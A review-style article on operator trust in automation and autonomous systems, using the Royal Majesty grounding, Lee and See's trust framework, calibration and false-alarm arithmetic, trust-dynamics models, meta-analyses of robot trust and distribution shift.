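# Operator Trust in Autonomous Systems: Purpose, Capability and Reliability

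## What it means to trust an autonomous system

Operator trust is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns people who direct, supervise or work alongside a system that acts on their behalf (a drone, an automated vehicle, a robot, a software agent) and who must decide how much to rely on it when they cannot check everything it does. In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might shape how people use machines much as it shapes how they deal with one another. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, brought together the research that followed, and researchers still use its terms.

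### One officer's decision

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the second officer of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* faced such a decision. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track using positions from a GPS (satellite navigation) receiver, and the map on the console showed the ship on that track. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, describes several signs that the ship was somewhere else. The officer expected a buoy that marked the traffic lane and did not see it. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights that ships in the lane do not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The officer could have checked the position by some other means, but he left the autopilot to carry on. He told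 the master that he had seen the buoy because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He took the helm only when the ship veered without warning. About five minutes later it ran onto a shoal some 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where he thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officer's trust was an attitude. He expected the navigation system to keep the ship on track, although he could not be certain it would and stood to lose badly if it failed. His reliance was his behavior, which was letting the autopilot steer and plotting his hourly positions from the GPS. Trustworthiness was a property of the navigation system itself, and the system had lost it the day before. About 52 minutes out of Bermuda, the GPS antenna cable had separated enough that the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates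 position from speed and heading and ignores drift. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. Trust and reliance stayed the same for a day and a half after the system stopped being trustworthy.

The NTSB thought that three and a half years of good service might have persuaded the watch officers that they no longer needed two independent sources of position. The second officer had joined the company only on 1 May, so he can only have known most of that record second-hand. Testimony and charts show that he relied on the GPS. It is fair to infer that he also trusted it, since the officers' testimony suggested that they thought it better than the other instruments aboard. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the console, and an officer may skip a check simply because it means leaving his chair.

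### Automation, autonomy and the limits of checking

The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot was fairly simple automation. It steered between waypoints that people had fixed before the voyage. Lee and See define automation broadly, as any technology that selects or transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. An autonomous system selects its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step direction. An autonomous ship told to reach Boston safely would choose its own route and change it for traffic and weather. The difference between automation and autonomy is one of degree, but it matters when reading the research because most experiments on operators used automation, and Lee and See themselves held in 2004 that automation did not yet show truly autonomous behaviour. Applying their account to newer systems therefore extends it, and that extension needs its own evidence.

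Fully checking an autonomous system is impractical. If its choice of action depends on thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether another vessel is crossing or whether a sensor has failed, those conditions combine in more than a billion ways, and an engineer who checked one combination a second would need about 34 years. Checking each choice as it occurs is no easier, because the operator must gather the same information and weigh the same options, which is the work the system was supposed to take over. Operators also have to rely on some kinds of automation before they have evidence of how it behaves. Lee and See point out that an operator can watch an aid that highlights possible targets without depending on it, but can learn how an automatic pump controller behaves only by letting it run the pump.

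Operators rely on trust for what they cannot check themselves. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) makes the same point about self-directed work teams, where trust has to take the place of supervision because managers cannot watch everyone. Partial checks are still useful. No officer could have verified the whole navigation system of the *Royal Majesty*, but the ship carried a second positioning receiver, Loran-C, which used land-based radio signals and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. Comparing its position with the main system's once an hour would probably have been enough to reveal the error.

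### From belief to reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Because the definition refers to goals, trust always concerns some task, and a person who does not depend on the system for anything has no need to trust it. Uncertainty matters because trust would be unnecessary if the result were guaranteed. Vulnerability means that the person has something to lose.

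They place this attitude in a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. The chain starts with beliefs, which come from experience, displays and other people's reports. An attitude is an evaluation of those beliefs, based on feeling as well as calculation. It inclines the person towards an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver believes that her lane-keeping system has held the lane on every motorway trip so far, feels comfortable with it, intends to use it today, and switches it on.

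Whether a driver who trusts the system intends to use it also depends on her workload, the effort of engaging it, the risk she sees in the road ahead and her confidence in her own driving. Lack of time or a mistake in setting the system up can then keep her from acting on that intention. She may trust the system completely and still drive by hand because the junction is two hundred metres away, so an observer who sees her steering cannot conclude that she distrusts it.

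Two experimental results make sense only if stated trust and actual reliance are different things. Lee and See report that people in a study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more willing to leave the automated aids unused. In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that reproduced their own performance exactly.

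Mayer and colleagues place trust one step later in the sequence. They define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. They also distinguish trust, the willingness to take a risk, from the later act of taking it. Lee and See object that defining trust as an intention or behaviour confuses its effects with those of workload and self-confidence. This is a good objection for experimenters who want to know which of the three to change, but researchers still disagree about which step should be called trust. Mayer and colleagues' definition has another drawback when applied to machines, because they meant it for a party that the truster perceives as acting with volition.

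Two of their distinctions still apply well to autonomous systems. The first is between trust and cooperation. People can cooperate without trust, for instance when a powerful manager will punish any betrayal, and a pilot may fly with the autopilot engaged because company rules require it. The second is between trust and predictability, which is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, so nobody brings him any. A driver who knows that her lane-keeping system loses the markings in heavy rain can predict that it will fail, so she does not trust it in those conditions.

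### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley named the ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Lee and See describe misuse more precisely, as relying on automation after unwittingly violating one of the assumptions it depends on.

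The *Royal Majesty* fits that description closely. The critical assumption was that the positions came from satellites. The crew failed to notice otherwise for more than 34 hours by the NTSB's count (Lee and See give 24), partly because their checks were not independent of the GPS. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. They also counted on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver had fallen back on dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and heading instruments, so they agreed almost perfectly even though both were wrong. The depth alarm might have warned the crew in time to save the ship, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero.

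Excessive trust was only part of the cause. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the officers' overreliance and the second officer's failure to act on what he and the lookouts saw, but it also cited the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system. The receiver signaled its change of mode with one second of chirps and a few small letters on its screen. It had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installers had not connected one. Parasuraman and Riley call it abuse when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the people who must work with it, and they observe that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

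Lee and See's example of disuse comes from the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit. One operator Zuboff quotes used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uneasy once computerisation had moved him away from them. His unease was understandable, because he had lost evidence he knew how to read and received unfamiliar evidence in its place. Whether the operators were wrong to refuse the controllers depends on how well the controllers worked. Lee and See give no figures for that, so the label of disuse rests on their judgement that the controllers would have helped.

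False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and often arise because designers overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and an alarm always detects it but also sounds in 1 per cent of the other hours. Over a thousand hours, the operator hears about eleven alarms, of which one is real. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will miss the real fault.

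### How closely trust fits the system

Overtrust tends to produce misuse and undertrust to produce disuse, so the practical aim is trust that fits the system. Lee and See describe this fit by its calibration, resolution and specificity, which a bridge-inspection drone can illustrate. In this example, the drone's trustworthiness is the number of inspections it would complete successfully in 100 flights, and the operator's trust is the number she expects. The figures are invented, and the common scale is a convenience, since trust is an attitude and cannot be measured directly.

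An operator's trust is calibrated when the success rate she expects matches the system's actual rate. If the drone would succeed on 90 flights in 100 and she expects 90, her trust is calibrated. If she expects 99, she overtrusts it by 9 points and has prepared for one failure when there will be ten. If she expects 60, she undertrusts it by 30 points and will probably inspect bridges by hand that the drone could have managed. Lee and See call this shortfall distrust. Rempel, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, uses that word only for a confident expectation of bad outcomes, which differs from expecting too few good ones. The term "undertrust" avoids confusing the two.

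Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes more capable systems from less capable ones. Suppose an operator has three drones that would succeed on 50, 75 and 95 flights in 100, and she expects 70, 73 and 76. The drones' success rates span 45 points, but her expectations span only 6. She looks well calibrated on average, because her mean expectation is 73 and the drones' mean is just over 73. Yet she overtrusts the worst drone by 20 points and undertrusts the best by 19. An average over a fleet, or over a group of operators, can hide errors of this size.

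Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions or modes rather than to the system as a whole. The drone might hold its course on 98 flights in 100 but identify damage correctly on only 70. An operator who relies on a single overall figure of 84 undertrusts the navigation by 14 points and overtrusts the identification by 14, and the second error can leave a crack in a bridge undetected. Operators can trust functions separately. Lee and See cite experiments on process control in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

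Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in what the system can do, from moment to moment or from one situation to the next. If the drone succeeds on 95% of flights in calm air and 60% in gusty wind, and one flight in ten is gusty, its long-run success rate is 91.5%. An operator who relies on that figure underestimates the drone by 3.5 percentage points in calm air, which does little harm, but overestimates it by 31.5 points in gusty wind. Similarly, the *Royal Majesty* officers' trust in the GPS was probably about right over three and a half years, but badly wrong for the voyage they were on.

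In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than maximum trust. They surveyed 938 members of the public about facial recognition for policing and biometric payment, and they treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. That seems sensible as a warning sign, but a questionnaire measures only how much people trust a system, and calibration also depends on how well the system works. Without knowing how well the payment system works, we can't rule out that complete trust in it is warranted.

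### Performance, process and purpose

Calibration concerns how much an operator trusts a system, which is separate from the grounds for that trust. Lee and See divide those grounds into three categories, which Lee and Moray proposed in 1992. Performance is what the system does now and has done in the past. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. Purpose can be a ground for trust even if the machine has no intentions of its own, because its design embodies those of the people who built it.

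Purpose, capability and reliability all have precedents in research on trust between people. Mayer and colleagues held that people seem trustworthy because of their ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill in a given field, integrity is adherence to principles that the truster accepts, and benevolence is goodwill, with motives that align with the truster's. The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied couples, had proposed another set in 1985. Predictability concerns a partner's specific behaviour, dependability concerns the partner's lasting dispositions, and faith is a sense of security about the partner's motives in a future that nobody can check. Zuboff described something similar among workers adapting to new technology, who went from trial and error to understanding and then to a leap of faith.

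| Lee and See | What the operator asks | Mayer and colleagues | Rempel, Holmes and Zanna | Zuboff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What does it do, and how well? | Ability | Predictability | Trial and error |
| Process | How does it work? | Integrity | Dependability | Understanding |
| Purpose | Why did people make it? | Benevolence | Faith | Leap of faith |

The rows correspond less neatly than a table suggests. Lee and See sorted the terms of fourteen earlier works under their three headings, and five of those works have no term for process. The evidence behind the work on couples is also thinner than its influence suggests. Looking back after forty years, Rempel calls the 1985 study seriously under-powered by today's standards and its results preliminary. The three bases are best taken as a useful way to sort the information an operator might have, rather than as an established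 psychological model.

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna also treated their three bases of trust as stages in a relationship, with predictability first and faith last. In 1987 Bonnie Muir applied the idea to machines and argued that trust in automation would grow in the same order. But in her later experiment with Neville Moray, operators who had read a written description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it, and dependability and predictability became important only afterwards. Lee and See resolved this by dropping the stages and allowing an operator to start from any of the three, depending on the information available. On the first day with a new system, for example, an operator usually has a manual but no record of its performance.

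Capability and reliability both belong under performance, which for Lee and See covers ability, predictability and reliability, but they are distinct. For example, one drone might detect cracks a millimetre wide on 80 flights in 100, while another detects nothing narrower than five millimetres but does that on 99. The first drone is more capable and the second more reliable. The second drone's reliability does not help an engineer worried about three-millimetre cracks, because it cannot detect them. The term "reliability" can cause confusion because Rempel now uses it for the middle term of the 1985 set, which concerns lasting dispositions and falls under process.

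A record of performance covers only the conditions the system has already worked in. In other conditions, the operator has to rely on process and purpose. The record on the *Royal Majesty* was excellent. As for process, the NTSB concluded that the officers probably did not know their position alarm could not detect that a receiver was running on dead reckoning. As for purpose, the autopilot's makers had designed it on the assumption that any device identifying itself as a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions, and they said nobody had told them that this one would do otherwise. The ship was therefore using the autopilot outside its designers' intent, which the officers could not have learned from any number of good voyages.

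## Capability and reliability: what operators learn from performance

An operator has to judge from a system's successes and failures both what it can do and how consistently it does it, but the record mixes the two. Suppose two inspection drones have each flown 100 times, sometimes in awkward places (hard flights) and sometimes in the open (easy flights). Drone A succeeded on 56 of 80 hard flights and all 20 easy ones. Drone B succeeded on 10 of 20 hard flights and 76 of 80 easy ones. B has the higher total, 86 successes to 76, but A did better on both hard flights (70% against 50%) and easy ones (100% against 95%). An operator who goes by the totals will put more trust in B, the weaker drone, because most of its flights were easy.

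Even when the task stays the same, a short record is weak evidence of reliability. A drone that succeeds on 80% of its flights has about a 38% chance of succeeding on at least nine of its first ten, and its operator could easily conclude that its success rate is 90%. Rare failures are even harder to learn about. A drone that fails once in a hundred flights has a 5% chance of completing 300 flights without a failure.

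*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study in which a robot either succeeded or failed at each step, found that the way people observed changes in reliability differed from what the probabilities predicted. Operators can also count successes only if they find out which decisions were correct. Strickland and colleagues (2024), who model how people learn the reliability of automation, treat each experience as an observation of whether the automation's decision was correct. Outside the laboratory, operators often can't make that observation. If a baggage scanner passes a bag and nobody opens it, nobody learns whether the scanner was right.

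### What one accuracy figure hides

A threat-detection system can miss a real threat or raise a false alarm. Accuracy, the share of all cases the system classifies correctly, does not distinguish between these errors.

A hypothetical detector examines 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) are real threats. It detects 95% of the threats and sounds a false alarm on 5% of the 9,900 harmless cases, which gives 95 true alarms, 5 misses and 495 false alarms. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, are real. Its overall accuracy is 95%, lower than the 99% that a detector would score by never sounding an alarm.

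Engineers distinguish a detector's sensitivity, written *d*′, from the threshold at which it sounds. Sensitivity is how well the detector can tell threats from harmless cases, measured as the distance between the typical readings for the two, in standard deviations. In the example, *d*′ is about 3.3 if the readings follow the usual bell curves. If operators raised the threshold on the same detector until only 1% of harmless cases set it off, it would detect about 83% of threats.

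| Setting | Threats detected | Threats missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% | 95.0% |
| High threshold | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% | 98.8% |
| Never sounds | 0 | 100 | 0 | none | 99.0% |

Raising the threshold does not change the detector's underlying capability. It increases accuracy by nearly four points but more than triples the number of missed threats. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a wasted check, which accuracy does not measure.

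Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) simulated a drone that inspected roads for potholes. In good weather its automatic inspection was 90% accurate with a *d*′ of 1.8. In bad weather these fell to 50% and 0.1, which means it could hardly tell a pothole from bare road. They set the rate of potholes at 30%, so a drone that never reported one would have missed them all but still been right about 70% of the time, more often than the simulated drone in bad weather.

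False alarms affect whether an operator should act on an alarm, while misses affect whether she can attend to something else when the detector is silent. With the low threshold, alarms are correct 16% of the time and silence is correct 99.95% of the time (9,405 cases out of 9,410). She would be well calibrated if she doubted the alarms and relaxed between them. Researchers on warning systems call acting on an alarm "compliance" and relaxing during silence "reliance", though Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly. A single trust rating, such as 60, doesn't show which of the two an operator meant.

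False alarms reduce compliance. Lee and See report that people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms. They cite a 1995 study in which Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that gossip understating the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowing. So operators learn about false alarms from other people as well as from the alarm itself.

Misses should make an operator less willing to relax while the alarm is silent, but only if she learns of them. She discovers a false alarm as soon as she checks and finds nothing, but may discover a miss only when the harm occurs, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did after their position alarm had stayed silent for a day and a half. Operators therefore probably learn more from experience about false alarms than about misses, even where misses are more dangerous. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings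 and colleagues, 2011), which pooled research up to 2010, noted that there was little empirical work on how a robot's false alarms affect trust.

### How trust moves from trial to trial

Most research has taken a snapshot of trust, with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. A snapshot cannot show how an operator got to her rating, or where it is heading. In 1992 Lee and Moray measured trust repeatedly while people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could leave to automatic controllers or operate by hand. They then used time-series analysis, which relates each measurement to the ones before it, to build what they called a trust transfer function. A stripped-down version of such a model is:

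*T(t) = φ·T(t−1) + a·P(t) − b·F(t) + e(t)*

Here *t* is the trial number, and each trial is one run of the plant. *T(t)* is the operator's trust after trial *t*, and *T(t−1)* is her trust after the previous one. *P(t)* is how well the system performed on trial *t*, for instance the percentage of the milk processed correctly. *F(t)* is the size of any fault on that trial, or zero if there was none. The weights *φ*, *a* and *b* set how much previous trust, performance and faults each affect *T(t)*. The last term, *e(t)*, covers anything the other terms leave out, such as the operator's mood.

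Suppose, with invented weights, that *φ* is 0.6, *a* is 0.4, *b* is 20 and a fault counts as 1. If performance stays at 90%, trust settles at 90. If a fault then cuts performance to 80% for one trial, trust drops to 54 + 32 − 20 = 66. Performance returns to 90% on the next trial, but trust climbs only to about 76, then 81, then 85, because 60% of the previous rating carries over and each good trial closes 40% of the remaining gap. If the fault persists instead, the same carry-over makes trust fall gradually, to 66, 52 and 43 on its way to 30.

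Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation of four experiments on the simulated plant, also found that both passing and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. An experimenter who measures trust just after a fault will therefore get a different result from one who waits five more trials, though both results are valid.

Faults have a term of their own, in addition to their effect on performance, because an operator can see a fault that does no damage, for instance when she catches it in time. In the example, if she had kept performance at 90% by stepping in, her trust would still have fallen from 90 to 70. In two experiments on simulated process control, Muir and Moray (1996) also found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced operators' trust, even if it had no effect on the system's overall performance.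 The operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, and their ratings otherwise changed very little with experience.

That finding seems to conflict with a later hypothesis. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) proposed that outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result, affects how operators adjust their trust from moment to moment. An operator with a strong outcome bias should forgive a fault that did no harm, but Muir and Moray's operators did not. The finding and the hypothesis can both be true if operators have some outcome bias but not enough to make them overlook a visible mistake. The tasks may also have differed too much for a meaningful comparison.

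Lee and Moray suggested that an operator's choice between automatic and manual control depends on her trust in the controller and her confidence that she could do the job herself. If she expects the controller to succeed 70 times in 100, she will leave it on when she puts her own figure at 60 and switch it off when she puts it at 80. Lee's second experiment supported this model. Trust and self-confidence, combined in a time-series model with a fixed bias for each operator, explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the three automatic controllers. Some of that variance was explained by the fixed biases, which Lee's third experiment showed corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. Part of the model's fit therefore reflected attitudes that operators held before they had seen the plant perform.

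His operators also monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. This is sensible, but operators who check a trusted controller less are more likely to miss its mistakes, and so have fewer reasons to lower their trust. An operator who has switched a controller off gets no evidence that it has improved. In both cases, what operators learn from performance depends on how much they already trust the system.

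### When disappointments weigh more than successes

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) keeps the core of the 1992 approach but drops the assumption that good and bad performance have equal and opposite effects on trust. Fifty-one volunteers each supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 km across. They used a slider to set how widely the robots spread out. A wide formation moved faster but was less likely to confirm the survivors it passed. The volunteers also did subtraction sums and reported rises and falls in their trust in steps of five percentage points. The simulation paused after 45 seconds without a report.

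In their model, the next level of trust is a weighted sum of the present level, recent performance and a constant. Performance is the recent rate of finding survivors minus a longer-term average rate, which stands in for the supervisor's expectations. A team that was finding a survivor every minute and has found none for two minutes therefore has negative performance, even if nothing has broken down. The model uses one set of weights when performance is negative and another when it is zero or positive. Further settings near the ends of the scale keep the estimate between 0% and 100%. The model does not need anyone to label faults, which is an advantage with autonomous systems because they can choose a bad route without malfunctioning.

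Across all the volunteers, a shortfall moved trust by about a fifth more than an equal excess, but individuals varied considerably. Williams and colleagues clustered them by how much of their previous trust carried over after good and bad performance. They called 59.2% of them ambivalent, 32.6% pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it) and about 8% optimistic. Even in the ambivalent group, where trust carried over about equally in both cases, the weight on a shortfall was 2.7 times the weight on an excess, so a model with one weight for both would get that group wrong.

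The clusters need careful interpretation. The percentages match 49 people rather than 51, and they imply that the optimistic cluster had only four members. In the pessimistic cluster, the fitted weights on performance are negative. Leaving aside the model's other terms, this would mean that these supervisors trusted the robots slightly more after a disappointing spell. It seems more likely that the robots' rate of finding survivors, measured this way, had little to do with these supervisors' trust.

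Williams and colleagues fitted the models to each person's first full session and tested them on the second. All three cluster models had a lower worst-case error than the single model fitted to everyone, and the pessimistic and optimistic ones also beat models fitted to each individual. They attribute this to overfitting, since people responded differently in the second session and the individual models had fitted the first too closely. That is plausible, but they compared the largest error for any one person, and a cluster of four has fewer chances of containing a bad case than a sample of 51. The result justifies trying the method on more people, but doesn't yet justify putting it in an operator's display.

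A display that used clusters would also need a way to assign each new operator to one. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes a decision tree that assigned people to one of three types with 70% accuracy. This single accuracy figure warrants the same suspicion as the others, because calling everyone in Williams and colleagues' sample ambivalent would have been right 59% of the time.

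### Does performance matter most?

A robot system called SWORD was deployed in Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations. Hancock and colleagues report that it was fully operational but that soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe. A bomb-disposal unit, by contrast, named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work. These stories suggest that whether people trust a robot depends on its performance, and meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, seem to support this.

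The 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues collected 29 studies of trust in robots. Ten of them gave 69 usable correlations between trust and some other factor. Eleven gave 47 usable comparisons between groups in experiments, expressed as *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. (This *d* is unrelated to a detector's *d*′.) In 2016 Kristin Schaefer, who had worked on that meta-analysis, and her colleagues extended the work to automation of all kinds. They used 16 studies with 63 correlations and 30 studies with 164 group comparisons, expressed as *g*, a measure closely related to *d*.

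| Factor | 2011, correlation (studies) | 2011, *d* (studies) | 2016, correlation | 2016, *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors together | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The robot or automation | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) | – | – |
| Robot's attributes, such as appearance | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) | – | – |
| The human | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) | 0.16 | 0.49 |
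| The environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) | too few studies | too few studies |

A *d* of 0.71 is a substantial effect. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, the average person with the better-performing robot trusts it more than about 76% of the other group trust theirs. A correlation of 0.34 is more modest, with performance accounting for roughly 12% of the variation in trust. Performance ranks first in both 2011 columns, and Hancock and colleagues conclude that it has the greatest influence on trust in robots.

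The figure of 0.71 rests on two studies with 554 participants between them. The sample is respectable and the results agree closely (0.71 and 0.74), but two studies cannot cover many kinds of robot or many ways of performing badly, a problem Hancock and colleagues raise themselves. The figure for human factors also rests on two studies, but one found an effect of 0.01 and the other an effect of −0.88. Their average of −0.02 reflects only a shortage of evidence, and does not show that the operator's own characteristics hardly matter.

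The 2016 results support this. With more studies, the effect of human factors in experiments rose from nothing to 0.49, close to the 0.53 for the automation. The wider range of technology may explain part of the change, so it is not a clean test. The correlations were still clearly higher for the automation, at 0.41 against 0.16 for human factors. Hancock and colleagues later updated their own analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021) and identified significant factors in all three categories, human, robot and context. Koren, Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek (2022), in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, summarise the update as confirming that robot factors have more impact than human factors, while adding human factors such as satisfaction with the interaction. Classing satisfaction as a human factor is doubtful, though, because people are more satisfied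 with a robot that works, so their satisfaction may partly reflect its performance.

The meta-analyses give good grounds for thinking that performance has a real and fairly large effect on trust, but much weaker grounds for ranking it above everything else. Studying an effect more often makes the estimate steadier but does not in itself make the effect larger. The size of an effect in an experiment depends on how much the experimenter varies the factor, and performance is easy to vary. An experimenter can make a robot fail half the time for one group and never for the other, but she can't vary her volunteers' upbringing and is unlikely to vary what the robot is for. If everybody in a study knows that the robot is a harmless laboratory machine built to sort blocks, its purpose can't explain any difference in their trust, however much purpose might matter to a soldier handed a captured drone.

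### Reliability that changes while reported trust stays put

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) found no rise in trust when a simple decision aid became more reliable and no fall when it became less so. Both changes would be expected if performance drives trust.

Holland and colleagues recruited 139 people online and asked them to judge whether images of blue and orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49, contained more blue or more orange. After each answer, an automated aid gave its recommendation, and the participant could keep or change the answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten trials, participants used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated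 detection system". The researchers excluded everyone whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, reasoning that they were probably not trying, which left 40 people in each group.

Trust stayed roughly level over the blocks in both groups, even though the aid went from useless to perfect in one and from perfect to useless in the other. The change in trust over the blocks did not differ between the groups (*p* = 0.74). Average trust did not differ either, but that means little by itself. Both groups met the same six levels of reliability in opposite orders, so each had an aid that was right 75% of the time overall, and the averages could have been equal even if trust had followed reliability perfectly.

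Behaviour did change. Holland and colleagues measured dependence, or how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with their own. Dependence tended to rise in the group with the improving aid and fall in the other group. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was on its own. The accuracy of participants' final answers followed the aid's reliability much more strongly than dependence did.

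That last finding is weaker evidence of adjustment than it looks, because final accuracy would have followed the aid's reliability even if no participant had adjusted to it. Suppose a participant's own answers are right 70% of the time, and she switches in half of all disagreements whatever the aid's record. Her final accuracy will be 60% when the aid is right half the time and 85% when it is always right. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, an earlier study by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, used a similar colour task but had only accuracy as evidence of dependence, so Holland and colleagues added a direct measure. Reported trust in the earlier study fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was getting better. Holland and colleagues suspect that asking people to answer before they see the advice changes how they perceive it.

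One likely reason trust stayed level here, when faults moved it so clearly in the pasteurisation plant, is that participants could hardly see the aid's reliability change, whereas operators in the plant could see a fault happen. Holland and colleagues suggest that people lacked the feedback to know how they themselves were doing. Without knowing the right answers, they could not score the aid either, and could observe only how often it agreed with them. For a participant who is right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the aid's, agreement rises only from 50% to 70% as the aid's reliability goes from 50% to 100%. Each ten-point step in reliability adds two agreements in a block of 50 trials, which few people would notice.

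Dependence may also rise without any change in trust. This participant is right in 70% of her disagreements with the aid when it is right half the time, and in none of them when it is perfect. If she tends to feel less sure of the images she gets wrong, and switches whenever she feels unsure, she will switch more often in the reliable blocks even if she has formed no view of the aid's reliability. Holland and colleagues did not test this. Their self-confidence question, asked every ten trials, was about the task as a whole and was too coarse to show it. A measure of confidence on each image would settle it.

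The stakes were also low. Participants earned four Canadian dollars, plus two more if they were over 70% accurate, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Lee and See define trust as requiring some vulnerability, so a participant with so little to lose may be using the slider to give an opinion of the aid rather than to report trust in it. The experiment therefore doesn't overturn the finding that performance affects trust, but it suggests that reliability has to become visible before it can affect trust.

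Operators may not change their behaviour even when they can see that a system's reliability has changed. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, the screen always showed the reliability of the automatic inspection, and an indicator dropped when the weather turned bad. Participants who received no further prompt kept choosing the automatic inspection.

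## How the operating environment changes what can be trusted

In Okamura and Yamada's simulation, bad weather made the drone far less accurate, although the drone itself did not change. Reliability depends on both the system and its environment, so a success rate means little without the conditions in which it was measured.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its engineers built it for. The term comes from automated driving, where the domain might be motorways in daylight, at up to 100 km/h, with visible lane markings and no snow. The makers' claims about the system apply only within those limits, though it may still work outside them.

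In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) expects that a robot built to lead people out of a building in an emergency will typically need a map of the building and the location of its exits. If someone later closes off a hallway, the robot could lead people to an exit that no longer exists. An accurate map is therefore part of the robot's domain. Wagner thinks such robots will need annual testing, like other emergency equipment.

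Systems that learn from data have less clear limits, because nobody can list every condition in the training examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system encounters in use and those in its training or testing. The conditions may be familiar but occur in different proportions, as when a drone tested mostly in summer flies in a foggy autumn, or they may be new, as when its camera records snow for the first time. The proportions can change while the system stays within its design domain, since a domain usually states which conditions are acceptable, not how often they will occur.

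### The same drone on a different mix

A system's overall success rate depends on how often it meets each operating condition. A hypothetical inspection drone succeeds on 98% of flights in clear conditions and 70% in degraded ones, such as fog or dust. Its makers test it on a mix of 95% clear flights and 5% degraded ones, which gives an overall success rate of 96.6%. The buyer's flights are 40% clear and 60% degraded, so the buyer's rate is 81.2%.

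| Mix | Calculation | Overall success | Failures per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, 95:5 | 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 70 | 96.6% | 34 |
| Deployment, 40:60 | 0.40 × 98 + 0.60 × 70 | 81.2% | 188 |

The buyer sees more than five times as many failures as she expected from the test, although the drone performs exactly as it did then. Each extra percentage point of flights in degraded conditions lowers overall success by 0.28 points. If the job requires 90% success, she can use the drone only where less than about 29% of flights are in degraded conditions.

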